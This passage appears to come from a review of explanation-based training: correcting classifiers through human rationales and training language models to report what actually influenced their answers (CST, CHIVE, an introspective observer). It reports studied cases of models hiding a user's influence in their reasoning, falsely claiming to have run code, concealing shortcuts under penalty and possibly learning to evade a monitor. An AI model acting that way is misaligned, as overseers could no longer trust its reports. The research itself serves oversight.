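One post compared admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators had labelled it hate speech and marked words such as "refugees", "rabid" and "foxes". Ordinary BERT spread its attention over less relevant words and gave hate speech a probability of 7%. The supervised version focused on the metaphor, as the annotators had, and raised the probability to 39%. It still classified the post as "offensive", with a probability of 60%, so its explanation supported a label that it did not predict.

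Eilertsen and colleagues also raised the strength of the penalty from 0 to 100. Overlap with the highlights rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while classification performance hardly changed. They see this as a good result because the explanations improved with almost no loss in performance. It could also mean that the supervised head has little influence on the label. Researchers could check this by changing that head's weights in the finished model and observing whether the label changes.

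### Correcting a model through its explanations

The annotators in these studies explained labels without seeing the trained model's explanations. A person who sees a model's explanation can correct it, as Davis's expert did with MYCIN. Such corrections would fit naturally into interactive machine learning, but *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have traditionally explored that field separately from XAI, and that most work in it does not explicitly consider explanations.

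One exception is CAIPI, a method from Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*. The name refers to caipirinhas, which are made with limes, because the method uses LIME to explain predictions. It works in a loop:

1. The program trains a model on the examples that already have labels.
2. It picks an unlabelled example, typically one about which the model is uncertain.
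3. The model predicts a label, and LIME identifies the parts of the example that contributed most to the prediction.
4. The user sees the example, the prediction and the explanation. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not have counted. If both are right, she does nothing.
5. For each part she marked, the program makes one or more copies of the example with that part changed and the label kept.
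6. The program adds the example and the copies to the training data, retrains the model and returns to step 2, until the model is good enough or the user has answered a set number of questions.

Suppose the Marsh classifier correctly labels one of Joan Marsh's reviews negative and LIME highlights her name. The user marks the name as irrelevant. The program then adds copies of the review under other critics' names, still labelled negative. The classifier can't use Marsh's name to label these copies, so it has to learn from something in the review itself.

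For a simple classifier, the arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose it scores an example as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where only the first feature is relevant. Two copies have the same x₁, but x₂ is 3 in one and 8 in the other. If training gives both copies exactly the minimum score that their label requires, their scores are equal:

w₁x₁ + 3w₂ + b = w₁x₁ + 8w₂ + b

This is possible only if w₂ = 0, which means that the classifier ignores the irrelevant feature.

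Teso and Kersting tested the copies on pictures of clothing with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch revealed the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. A neural network trained on the original pictures got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one copy of each picture with a randomised patch raised this to 82%, and adding three or five raised it to about 85%.

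The user in that test was simulated and always spotted the patch. In another experiment with a simulated user, corrections had little effect on a classifier that tends to spread its weights over many features, but worked well on one that relies on only a few. A correct explanation therefore helps only if the model can represent what the user means.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

A developer can also penalise the model directly for relying on the wrong features. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives the example of a model meant to prioritise pneumonia patients for treatment. It had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. A doctor would know that relying on this pattern is dangerous, but the labels alone would not reveal the danger.

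Their training procedure minimises this quantity:

loss = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙⱼ × gₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. In this term, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct label for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model assigns to label k for that example.

The second term covers the right reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if a person marked feature j of the example as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The gradient gₙⱼ measures how much a tiny change in that feature would change the model's output (strictly, the sum of the logarithms of all its label probabilities). Each marked feature adds its squared gradient to the second term's sum, so a gradient of 0.2 adds 0.04 and a gradient of 0.1 adds 0.01, while unmarked features add nothing.

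The third term keeps the model's adjustable numbers θ small. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, and Ross and colleagues recommend setting λ₁ so that the first two terms are similar in size.

Ross and colleagues designed the loss to penalise wrong reasons rather than reward right ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when a model is very confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) objects that a model can avoid one wrong reason without learning a right one. It also argues that when developers know about a misleading pattern, removing it from the data is simpler and more effective.

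The approach depends on the model's explanations being faithful. Ross and colleagues state that constraining faithful explanations should change the model's behaviour. Gradients are faithful in a narrow sense, because they describe exactly how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. They are less informative about large changes. In principle, a network could learn to ignore a slight change in the shade of a patch and still change its answer when the patch goes from black to white.

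### Diseased leaves and agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the loss to detecting a fungal disease that causes leaf spots in sugar beet. They had 2,410 images of small discs cut from the leaves, 504 healthy and the rest infected. A camera recorded each disc at many wavelengths, including some beyond the visible range. A neural network separated healthy from infected discs with 99% accuracy, which seemed suspiciously high because many infected leaves had no visible spots.

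The leaf discs lay on agar, a nutrient gel. When Schramowski and colleagues mapped which regions had influenced the network, they found that its output for infected discs depended on the agar and little on the leaf, even when the leaf had spots. The gel under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so the pattern was real in the laboratory, but it would be useless in a field.

A plant biologist examined the model's explanations and judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network with a version of the loss that penalises gradients in a late layer instead of at the pixels. After retraining, the explanation maps highlighted the leaf, often at the disease spots.

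The researchers had no images without the agar problem, so they made some by replacing the background of the test images with a uniform value. The accuracies give equal weight to healthy and infected leaves, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with agar | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
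| Background replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The third row is the best evidence that the correction changed the network's behaviour as well as its maps. When the background held no useful information, the original network did no better than chance, while the corrected one was right about four times in five. But the corrected network did worse on the altered images than on the unaltered ones. It may still have relied partly on the agar, or the artificial backgrounds may have lowered its accuracy.

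The correction was less successful with a second network, which received only ordinary colour images, where early infection is hard to see. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000 but could not make the network ignore the background completely. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89% to 87%. Correcting a network's reason may not be enough if the data it receives contain no good alternative.

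This case also answers part of the objection to penalising wrong reasons. The biologist could be sure that the agar was irrelevant, but she could not have supplied the right reason, because even an expert may not know which region of a leaf should count in the early stages of disease.

### Does a corrected explanation show a corrected model?

Schramowski and colleagues chose the penalty strength for the first network by looking at the resulting maps. They could not tell from the maps alone whether the network had changed, so they needed the altered backgrounds to find out. They acknowledge that their approach assumes faithful explanations, and that researchers are still working on how to obtain them from deep networks.

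Viviano, Simpson and colleagues compared several methods of this kind, including the loss from Ross and colleagues, in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). They first used artificial images in which a network had to count crosses but could rely on the position of a box instead. Networks whose saliency maps matched the crosses better also performed better when the box became misleading.

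On medical images, however, the networks whose maps best matched the doctors' outlines were not reliably the most accurate. The misleading feature in these images was the place where they were taken or the angle of view, and the methods still improved accuracy when that feature changed between training and testing. Viviano and colleagues suggest that some causes of failure have no particular location in an image. For instance, a scanner may slightly affect every pixel, and a doctor's outline cannot exclude that effect.

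They also found the opposite mismatch. They trained one network on images in which they had scrambled everything except the crosses, so it could not learn about the box. It did well on the test, yet its maps still highlighted the box. A user who trusted the maps would have tried to correct a fault the network didn't have.

The most direct evidence comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026). They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the label, or a tint over the whole image. The garment's outline served as the human reason, and they compared two ways of using it. The first constrained the explanation, either by penalising importance outside the outline or by matching the importance map to it. The second changed the training data by adding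 images that showed only the garment.

Constraining the explanation increased the share of importance that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut stopped working. Training on garment-only images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points and had a smaller effect on the explanations. It worked best for the corner square and strongly misleading backgrounds, and less well for the tint, because cutting out the garment leaves its tint in place.

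How much the explanations improved also depended on the method used to produce them. The penalties acted on gradients, and gradient-based explanations improved most clearly. The gains were weaker and less consistent for LIME and other methods that alter the image. If the networks had fully switched from the shortcut to the garment, we would expect those methods to show the change more clearly too.

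Dembinsky and colleagues describe a network that at first relied heavily on the corner square. After training with a combination of methods, it did better without this shortcut and relied more on the garment. Its explanations also shifted to the garment, but they became less faithful. The original explanations had accurately pointed to the square. The new ones shifted further towards the garment than the network's behaviour had, which obscured its remaining reliance on the square.

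Constraining explanations can work as well as changing the data. In Teso and Kersting's test with the grey patches, the loss from Ross and colleagues reached the same 85% as CAIPI's copies. But a corrected explanation is not enough to show that the model has stopped using the feature the user objected to. To check this, the developer has to change that feature and see whether the model's answers change.

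Users may skip this check because a sensible explanation is persuasive. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the predictions of a simulated system that was learning to classify small black-and-white images. Without explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the correct rule. When the same predictions came with explanations that highlighted the right pixels, 65% believed it, and when the explanations highlighted the wrong pixels, 12% did. Judging a model by its explanations is reasonable if they are faithful, but if training has improved only the explanations, it leads people to trust a model that still has the fault.

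### How users could explain themselves

In CAIPI, the user can say little more than "this part should not count". *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes richer ways for people to explain their judgements to a system, but does not test them in an experiment.

Dix and colleagues' simplest proposal builds on a database program in which a user ticks the rows she wants and crosses out those she doesn't, and the program works out a general query. They would also let her mark the column that decided each choice, or add a remark such as "salary is small". If the program learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, it could be required to test salary before classifying the row with that remark.

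In a second proposal, the system challenges a surprising label by showing the user a similar case that she labelled differently. She might answer that a certain measurement is much larger in the new case, and the system would then look for a third case to test that answer. This would help with the omissions that make everyday explanations hard to use, since she would respond to each challenge by stating a distinction she had left out. A developer could also easily test her explanation on the retrained model by changing the measurement and checking whether the label changes.

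They also suggest letting people weight their reasons. A doctor could use sliders to give a high white blood cell count a weight of 0.8 in a diagnosis, fever 0.4 and the patient's history 0.2. XAI methods such as SHAP produce similar numbers for a model, so the two could be compared directly. But the doctor's weights would describe her own judgement, so matching them would make the model's explanation more plausible without making it faithful.

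Doctors also use concepts that are not in the data, such as "irregular heart rhythm". Dix and colleagues propose assigning one unit inside a neural network to such a concept. During training, if the doctor has said whether the rhythm is irregular, the system sets the unit to her answer before computing the diagnosis. It also adjusts the earlier layers so that they learn to produce that answer. The unit would then be part of both the computation and the explanation. Researchers would still have to test whether the diagnosis depends on it, since the same information could reach the output through other units.

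The last proposal is to let people explain their choices in free text. A teacher who prefers one of two chatbot answers could add that its vocabulary suits her middle-school students. Free text is the easiest form for people to provide but the hardest to train on, because the algorithm has to determine whether the remark applies only to this answer, to any answer for these students, or to every answer.

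That problem affects all the proposals. Someone may say that one job candidate was the best because of her doctorate and publications, and that another was the best because of his industry experience. Both explanations can be right about their own cases, but a system that turned either into a general rule would reject the other candidate. The biologist's correction avoided this difficulty because the agar was irrelevant in every image. Most reasons people give apply less widely, and Dix and colleagues leave open how a system should find out which cases each one covers.

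## Training models to explain their own behaviour

Schramowski and colleagues tested whether their trained network's answers changed when they replaced the agar behind the sugar beet leaves. Other researchers now train models on the results of such checks. The model explains its answer, the researchers measure what the answer depended on, and training favours explanations that fit the measurement, so no annotator has to explain the label.

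Explanations of a model's behaviour are harder to reuse than human explanations of a task. Researchers could collect highlights for film reviews in 2007 and reuse them in 2020, because a good reason to call a review negative doesn't depend on which model reads it. But an explanation of one model's behaviour may be wrong for another. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with A when given the hint "A", and with B without the hint. "The hint changed my answer" is correct for this model but wrong for one that answers A either way. Cheah and colleagues therefore built a separate dataset for each model they trained. The explanation can also become wrong for the first model, because training on explanations may change its answers too, for example so that it answers B with or without the hint.

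### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts train models to write chains of thought that let a reader predict their answers to changed inputs, the property called counterfactual simulatability. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), has five steps:

1. The researchers make pairs of questions. In one version of the method, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question leaves it out. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
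2. The model answers both questions. It writes one chain of thought for each original question with a cue, or 16 for each original question in the other version.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts the answer to the changed question. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction without the chain of thought, which shows whether the text helped or misled it.
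4. If no chain of thought is faithful, the model rewrites its reasoning to state what influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful texts more probable and the unfaithful ones less probable. The process then repeats from step 2, for up to six rounds.

Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the second logarithm finite, step 5 minimises

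loss = −R log p(faithful text) − 0.4 × R log(1 − p(unfaithful text))

where p is the probability the model gives to a text and its answer, and R is a weight that depends on whether the text helped or misled the simulator.

In one test question, a woman had eaten a donut that her husband was saving for the morning. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added that she thought the answer was no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no, but it answered yes when the researchers removed her opinion from the question. Before CST, the model's chain of thought mentioned her opinion but presented the minor nature of the offence as the reason for answering no. After CST, it first gave reasons for answering yes, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". A reader can predict from this second chain of thought that the model would answer yes without her opinion.

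CST did not make the model less deferential, and Hase and Potts did not intend it to. Unlike Anthropic's training on ethical reasons, which aims to change what a model does, CST aims to change what the model reports. A model can therefore pass the test while relying on evidence nobody should accept.

To score the experiments with cues, Hase and Potts treat the simulator as a monitor that has to detect when a cue changed the answer:

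G-mean = √(share of influenced answers it detects × share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

A monitor that always attributed the answer to the cue would detect every influenced answer but also flag every uninfluenced one, so it would score 0. CST raised the score by 35 points on planted cues, and gains ranged from 31 to 48 points across the four datasets in the main experiment. In the inference task, the monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Predictions from the answer alone hardly changed, so the improvement came from the chain of thought. Describing the test in the model's instructions also helped, but CST scored 25 points higher than the best instructions.

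The gain was only about 2 points with related questions instead of cues. The chains of thought became more informative on two of the four datasets. On the other two, the simulator improved just as much without reading them, so training had made the model's answers more predictable without making its reasoning more useful. Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two versions and saw no transfer between them.

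A likely reason for the difference is that a cue is a single influence that the model can disclose in one sentence. The answer to a related question could depend on almost anything the model has learned about the subject, and its chain of thought would have to include the relevant part. The results of the rewriting step fit this explanation, since it succeeded for nearly all the questions with cues but for at most 70% to 80% of the others.

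CST also did little to raise the monitor's score for cues against an answer, such as a planted comment marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, another large model, the score rose from 53% to 57% with these cues and from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an answer, even though cues against an answer changed the model's answers almost as often (18% of the time, compared with 22%). Hase and Potts connect this with older findings that language models handle negation badly. The model may also have partly learned a formula for admitting that it had followed a suggestion, which doesn't fit cases where it avoided an option.

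### Mentioning only what mattered

Cheah and colleagues use a simpler rule for the words and phrases they insert. An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. In their example about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report, the insertion is the word "secretly". The explanations in this table are invented.

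| Did "secretly" change the answer? | Explanation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Working secretly suggests that Jordan wanted the credit." | 1 |
| Yes | "People often do extra work to get the credit." | 0 |
| No | "Jordan secretly stayed late, which is a modest way to help." | 0 |
| No | "Jordan stayed late to help a colleague." | 1 |

The third explanation sounds as sensible as the fourth, and an annotator might prefer it, but it receives no reward because this model would have given the same answer without the word.

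In half the examples the insertion changed the original model's answer, so a model that always mentioned it, or never did, would earn an average reward of 0.5. For a whole set of explanations, the researchers report the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose an insertion changed the answer to 50 questions out of 100, and the model mentions it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others. The correlation is then

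(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6

Before using this reward, Cheah and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.537 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen3-8B. But when the same models had to explain their answers in their own words, they still left out influences they could identify when asked, and often wrote that the insertion had not affected their decision. They started to mention influences only after reinforcement learning with the reward, which raised the correlation for explanations to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

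These figures are for neutral words. For hints about what a teacher or someone else believes, the paper reports the same pair of scores (0.664 and 0.607) for detecting influences as for mentioning them, so one pair may be a copying mistake. Explanations also became shorter, especially when the model left out the insertion. Cheah and colleagues interpret this as caution, since a shorter explanation has fewer chances to mention something irrelevant, but it also gives the reader less context.

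A more serious problem is that the researchers used the original model to label which insertions mattered, and did not update those labels during training. As training changed the model's answers, some of the labels may have become false. The researchers acknowledge that part of the measured gain could come from the model changing its decisions to fit the old labels, rather than from better disclosure.

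### How far an old answer key still works

Out-of-date labels may be less harmful than they seem. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to state whether its answer would change if a cue disappeared. All the labels came from the model as it was before training. To limit how far its answers could drift, they minimised

loss = error in explanations + λ × change in answers

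where λ sets how strongly training holds the answers in place. Some answers changed anyway, so for some questions the old label no longer described the trained model. In those cases the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for planted hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals of requests, although it had only ever trained on the old labels. Without the second term the answers drifted further, and the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one.

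To look for a mechanism, the researchers also replaced parts of the model's internal activity and measured the effect on its answer and on its explanation. Replacements that affected one tended to affect the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the second term. This suggests the model learned to explain its answers using some of the same internal activity that produces them.

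Guo and colleagues tested how many wrong labels the method tolerates by generating new labels at every training step and making a fixed share of them wrong at random. The effect persisted when about 70% of the labels were right but disappeared at 60%. Labels from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, also worked, although they agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Another model's labels may do less damage than random errors because they follow patterns that Qwen partly shares. Still, Qwen's explanations were accurate 69% of the time with Llama's labels, compared with 88% with its own.

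A fixed set of labels can be good enough for training but not for testing. Guo and colleagues had to measure the model's behaviour again after training to show that its explanations matched its new behaviour.

### Describing what happens inside

Experiments on inputs reveal what a model responds to but not how it processes it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question, two of them about internal activity:

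- What does a particular feature respond to? A feature is a pattern of internal activity. If one is strong at the words "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". Automatic labelling tools supplied the descriptions for training.
- What happens if part of the internal activity changes? The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of", replacing some of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The output might then change from "France" to "Italy".
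- What happens if part of the input disappears? Here the researchers remove a hint from a multiple-choice question.

For questions about internal activity, researchers insert the list of numbers that represents that activity into the text as if it were a word. The model then learns to answer in ordinary language.

One study tested whether a model learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it. Qwen3-8B correctly predicted the effect of replacing parts of its internal activity in 64.0% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same examples about Qwen, did so in 54.1%. When predicting the effect of removing a hint, Qwen was correct in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%. Before any training on explanations, Qwen scored 5.0% on the first task and 8.9% on the second.

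The test with hints is the fairer comparison because both models read ordinary text, whereas in the other test Llama had to interpret another network's internal activity. Having similar internal activity seems to matter more than being the same model. When the task was to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, a trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, but its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, did just as well, scoring 77.0. A much larger Llama model scored 74.1 at best, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

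Li and colleagues note that this is not strictly self-explanation, because the copy that produces the explanations changes during training while the model it describes does not. They also warn developers to check such explanations with more rigorous methods when a lot is at stake.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted cues and inserted words test influences that researchers have chosen in advance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues describe CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system for finding influences that nobody planted. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most from real conversations with chatbots. Another language model, the investigator, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in up to about 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version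 and compares how often the behaviour occurs. A judging model then rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Each investigation costs about one to two dollars.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With 10 and 2 as inputs, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs a and b. Removing the rest of the script made almost no difference. The names had apparently led Gemma to treat max as the upper limit.

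The investigator's written explanations can be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects as an answer key. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out claims in between. Renaming the inputs lowered Gemma's error rate from 87% to 3%, so the claim about that edit counts as true. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from edits the investigator chose to try. After filters removed vague causes, effects that did not recur and edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

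The researchers then tested whether three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, help to judge these claims. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder translates them into descriptions, and a sparse autoencoder separates them into features, each with a short label. One group of predictors saw only the transcript and the claim, while the others could also consult one of the tools up to five times. Each score is the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

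| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same on a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with different settings and instructions meant to make the tools more useful.

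To find out why, Karvonen and colleagues examined the text from the natural-language autoencoder. The text usually described both the prompt feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript. It almost never stated that one caused the other, doing so for only 3 of the 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. Weaker clues were common, but adding them to a prediction from the transcript improved its score by only 0.001.

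Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the researchers changed that setting, the behaviour stopped. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. Since xqc is one, the predictor concluded that Gemma had produced the name as an example and that the default setting didn't matter. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

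The same kinds of tool had done well in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden habit, such as keeping a secret word. In those tests, the activations contained something that appeared nowhere in the prompt, which made it easy to spot. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often already in the prompt, and it is hard to work out which of the prompt's many details mattered.

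### Translating activations in practice

In a blog post about CHIVE, also called *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what the result means for Anthropic's safety reports on new models, which use such tools. Those reports mostly deal with more sophisticated behaviour than a misread function, and with questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt. Anthropic might report, for instance, that a model regarded its workaround for a restriction as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it not thought so, which is a causal claim. The researchers think that causal claims from these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They also recommend that reports separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

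Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can reveal. They think the CHIVE results neither validate nor invalidate Anthropic's use of the tools, because Anthropic's safety reports use them to investigate different questions from those in the test.

A translation of internal activity can be useful without identifying causes. If concealment appears in the translation while a model is writing code, someone can check the code, even if the translation doesn't show what prompted the concealment. CHIVE's test covered only the causes of behaviour that someone had already noticed.

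### Learning from CHIVE's experiments

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to produce training data. They showed a model one of its own transcripts with a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 such claims and Qwen3.5-397B from about 40,000. The larger model had acted as its own investigator, so its improvement can't have come from copying a stronger model.

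Both models improved at judging new claims, including claims about simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, which were unlike the training data. On these tests they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training but is generally more capable. They also improved on planted hints, which they had not trained on. When users added their own opinion to a question about who was in the wrong, the untrained Qwen3-8B always said its answer depended on the opinion. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was not. The larger model became better at telling these cases apart but still rarely answered yes, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had influenced its answer.

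Training the models to write explanations worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave these explanations to other models, which judged claims about edits. The explanations helped weak models, but strong models did worse with them than with the transcript alone, because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. Answering a question about one proposed cause is easier than finding the cause in a long conversation.

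### Does a model know itself best?

A model has what researchers call "privileged access" when it has information about itself that an outsider could not learn from the same evidence. Li and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but Karvonen and colleagues did not. Karvonen and colleagues trained the two models on claims about themselves and about each other, and neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that CHIVE's tasks are so varied that both models were still learning the basics of how the target behaves, and that an advantage might appear with more data.

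A more recent result suggests the opposite. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the assistant that talks to users. The two share the same network, but training rewards the observer only for accurate answers about the assistant. In one conversation, the assistant claimed to have run code when it hadn't, and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer correctly reported that no code had run.

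The observer scored 0.907 on average at detecting flattery, lies, cheating on programming tasks and similar behaviour, measured in the same way as the predictors in CHIVE. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. However, another outside model scored 0.828 from the transcripts alone, without this training. Being a separate model therefore can't account for the whole gap, and the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of sharing a network. The study also covered only one target model, and its tests asked for yes-or-no judgements.

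### Rewarding accuracy or appearance

CHIVE studied a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning. One prompt asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. Someone rating the text would probably find that explanation plausible, but the show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reward based on how the reasoning reads would have reinforced the wrong explanation, whereas a reward based on measured influence would favour mentioning the order of the list.

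Penalising a model for what it writes can make its explanations less reliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may soon stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

A model can avoid such a penalty either by not using the shortcut or by not disclosing it. When Cheah and colleagues' reward works as intended, it removes the second option, because an explanation that omits something that changed the answer gets no reward. CST also doesn't penalise the model for deferring to the donut eater, so the model has no incentive to hide its deference. A developer who wants less deference has to discourage it separately, without penalising the model for admitting it.

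The observer is one way to keep the two apart, since developers can train it for accuracy without changing what they reward in the assistant. But both roles use the same network, so training one can affect the other. After the observer was trained, questioning the assistant directly also revealed much more, and the detection score rose from 0.776 to 0.892. Influence in the opposite direction also seems possible, so the researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which could learn to evade the observer.

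Rewarding accuracy also has loopholes. A model can become easier to explain by changing its answers, as happened on two of Hase and Potts's datasets. Training also checks only the changes that researchers choose or their software generates. If none of those changes moves a show down the list, the model isn't penalized for an explanation that omits the order.

### What people still contribute

Experiments can reveal a model's reasons, but human explanations of labels still supply the standard for judging them. Measurements can show that Gemma's wrong answer depended on the names of two inputs, but to know that it was wrong, someone has to work out what the function returns, which is a question about the task. Similarly, no experiment on gpt-oss-120b can determine whether a user's opinion is a good reason to excuse eating the donut.

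People also decide which behaviour needs explaining. CHIVE's screening step took more manual work than any other part of the system. When the investigator had only written criteria, it flagged too many similar and uninteresting cases, so the researchers repeatedly reviewed its choices and built a pool of 185 examples to guide it. They also excluded some effects from their main test, such as small edits that changed the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Those effects are as real as the error about the function, but the researchers did not expect that anyone could predict them.

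The right level of detail depends on the reader. "The names max and min misled Gemma" is enough for a programmer who wants to avoid the problem. A researcher might also want to know that the names "upper" and "lower" caused the error 57% of the time, and that a comment explaining the calculation hardly helped. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write either a short paragraph or a full report with such figures, and found no consistent difference in how well the explanations worked. As far as tests of prediction show, developers may therefore be free to choose the length and structure that people prefer.

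Li and colleagues' models describe features in everyday phrases such as "city names", which readers can understand without knowing anything about networks. People's explanations could also show which terms a doctor or a film critic would use, and training could favour those terms among explanations that predict the model's behaviour equally well. A familiar term that predicts the behaviour less well than an awkward one makes the explanation easier to read but less faithful.

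Human reasons might also help researchers decide what to measure. If a doctor explains that asthma should never lower a pneumonia patient's priority, researchers could add asthma to a patient's record and see whether the model's ranking changes. The model's response would then determine whether its own explanation should mention asthma. None of these studies compared such human guidance with edits proposed by a language model, so how much the guidance would add is unknown.
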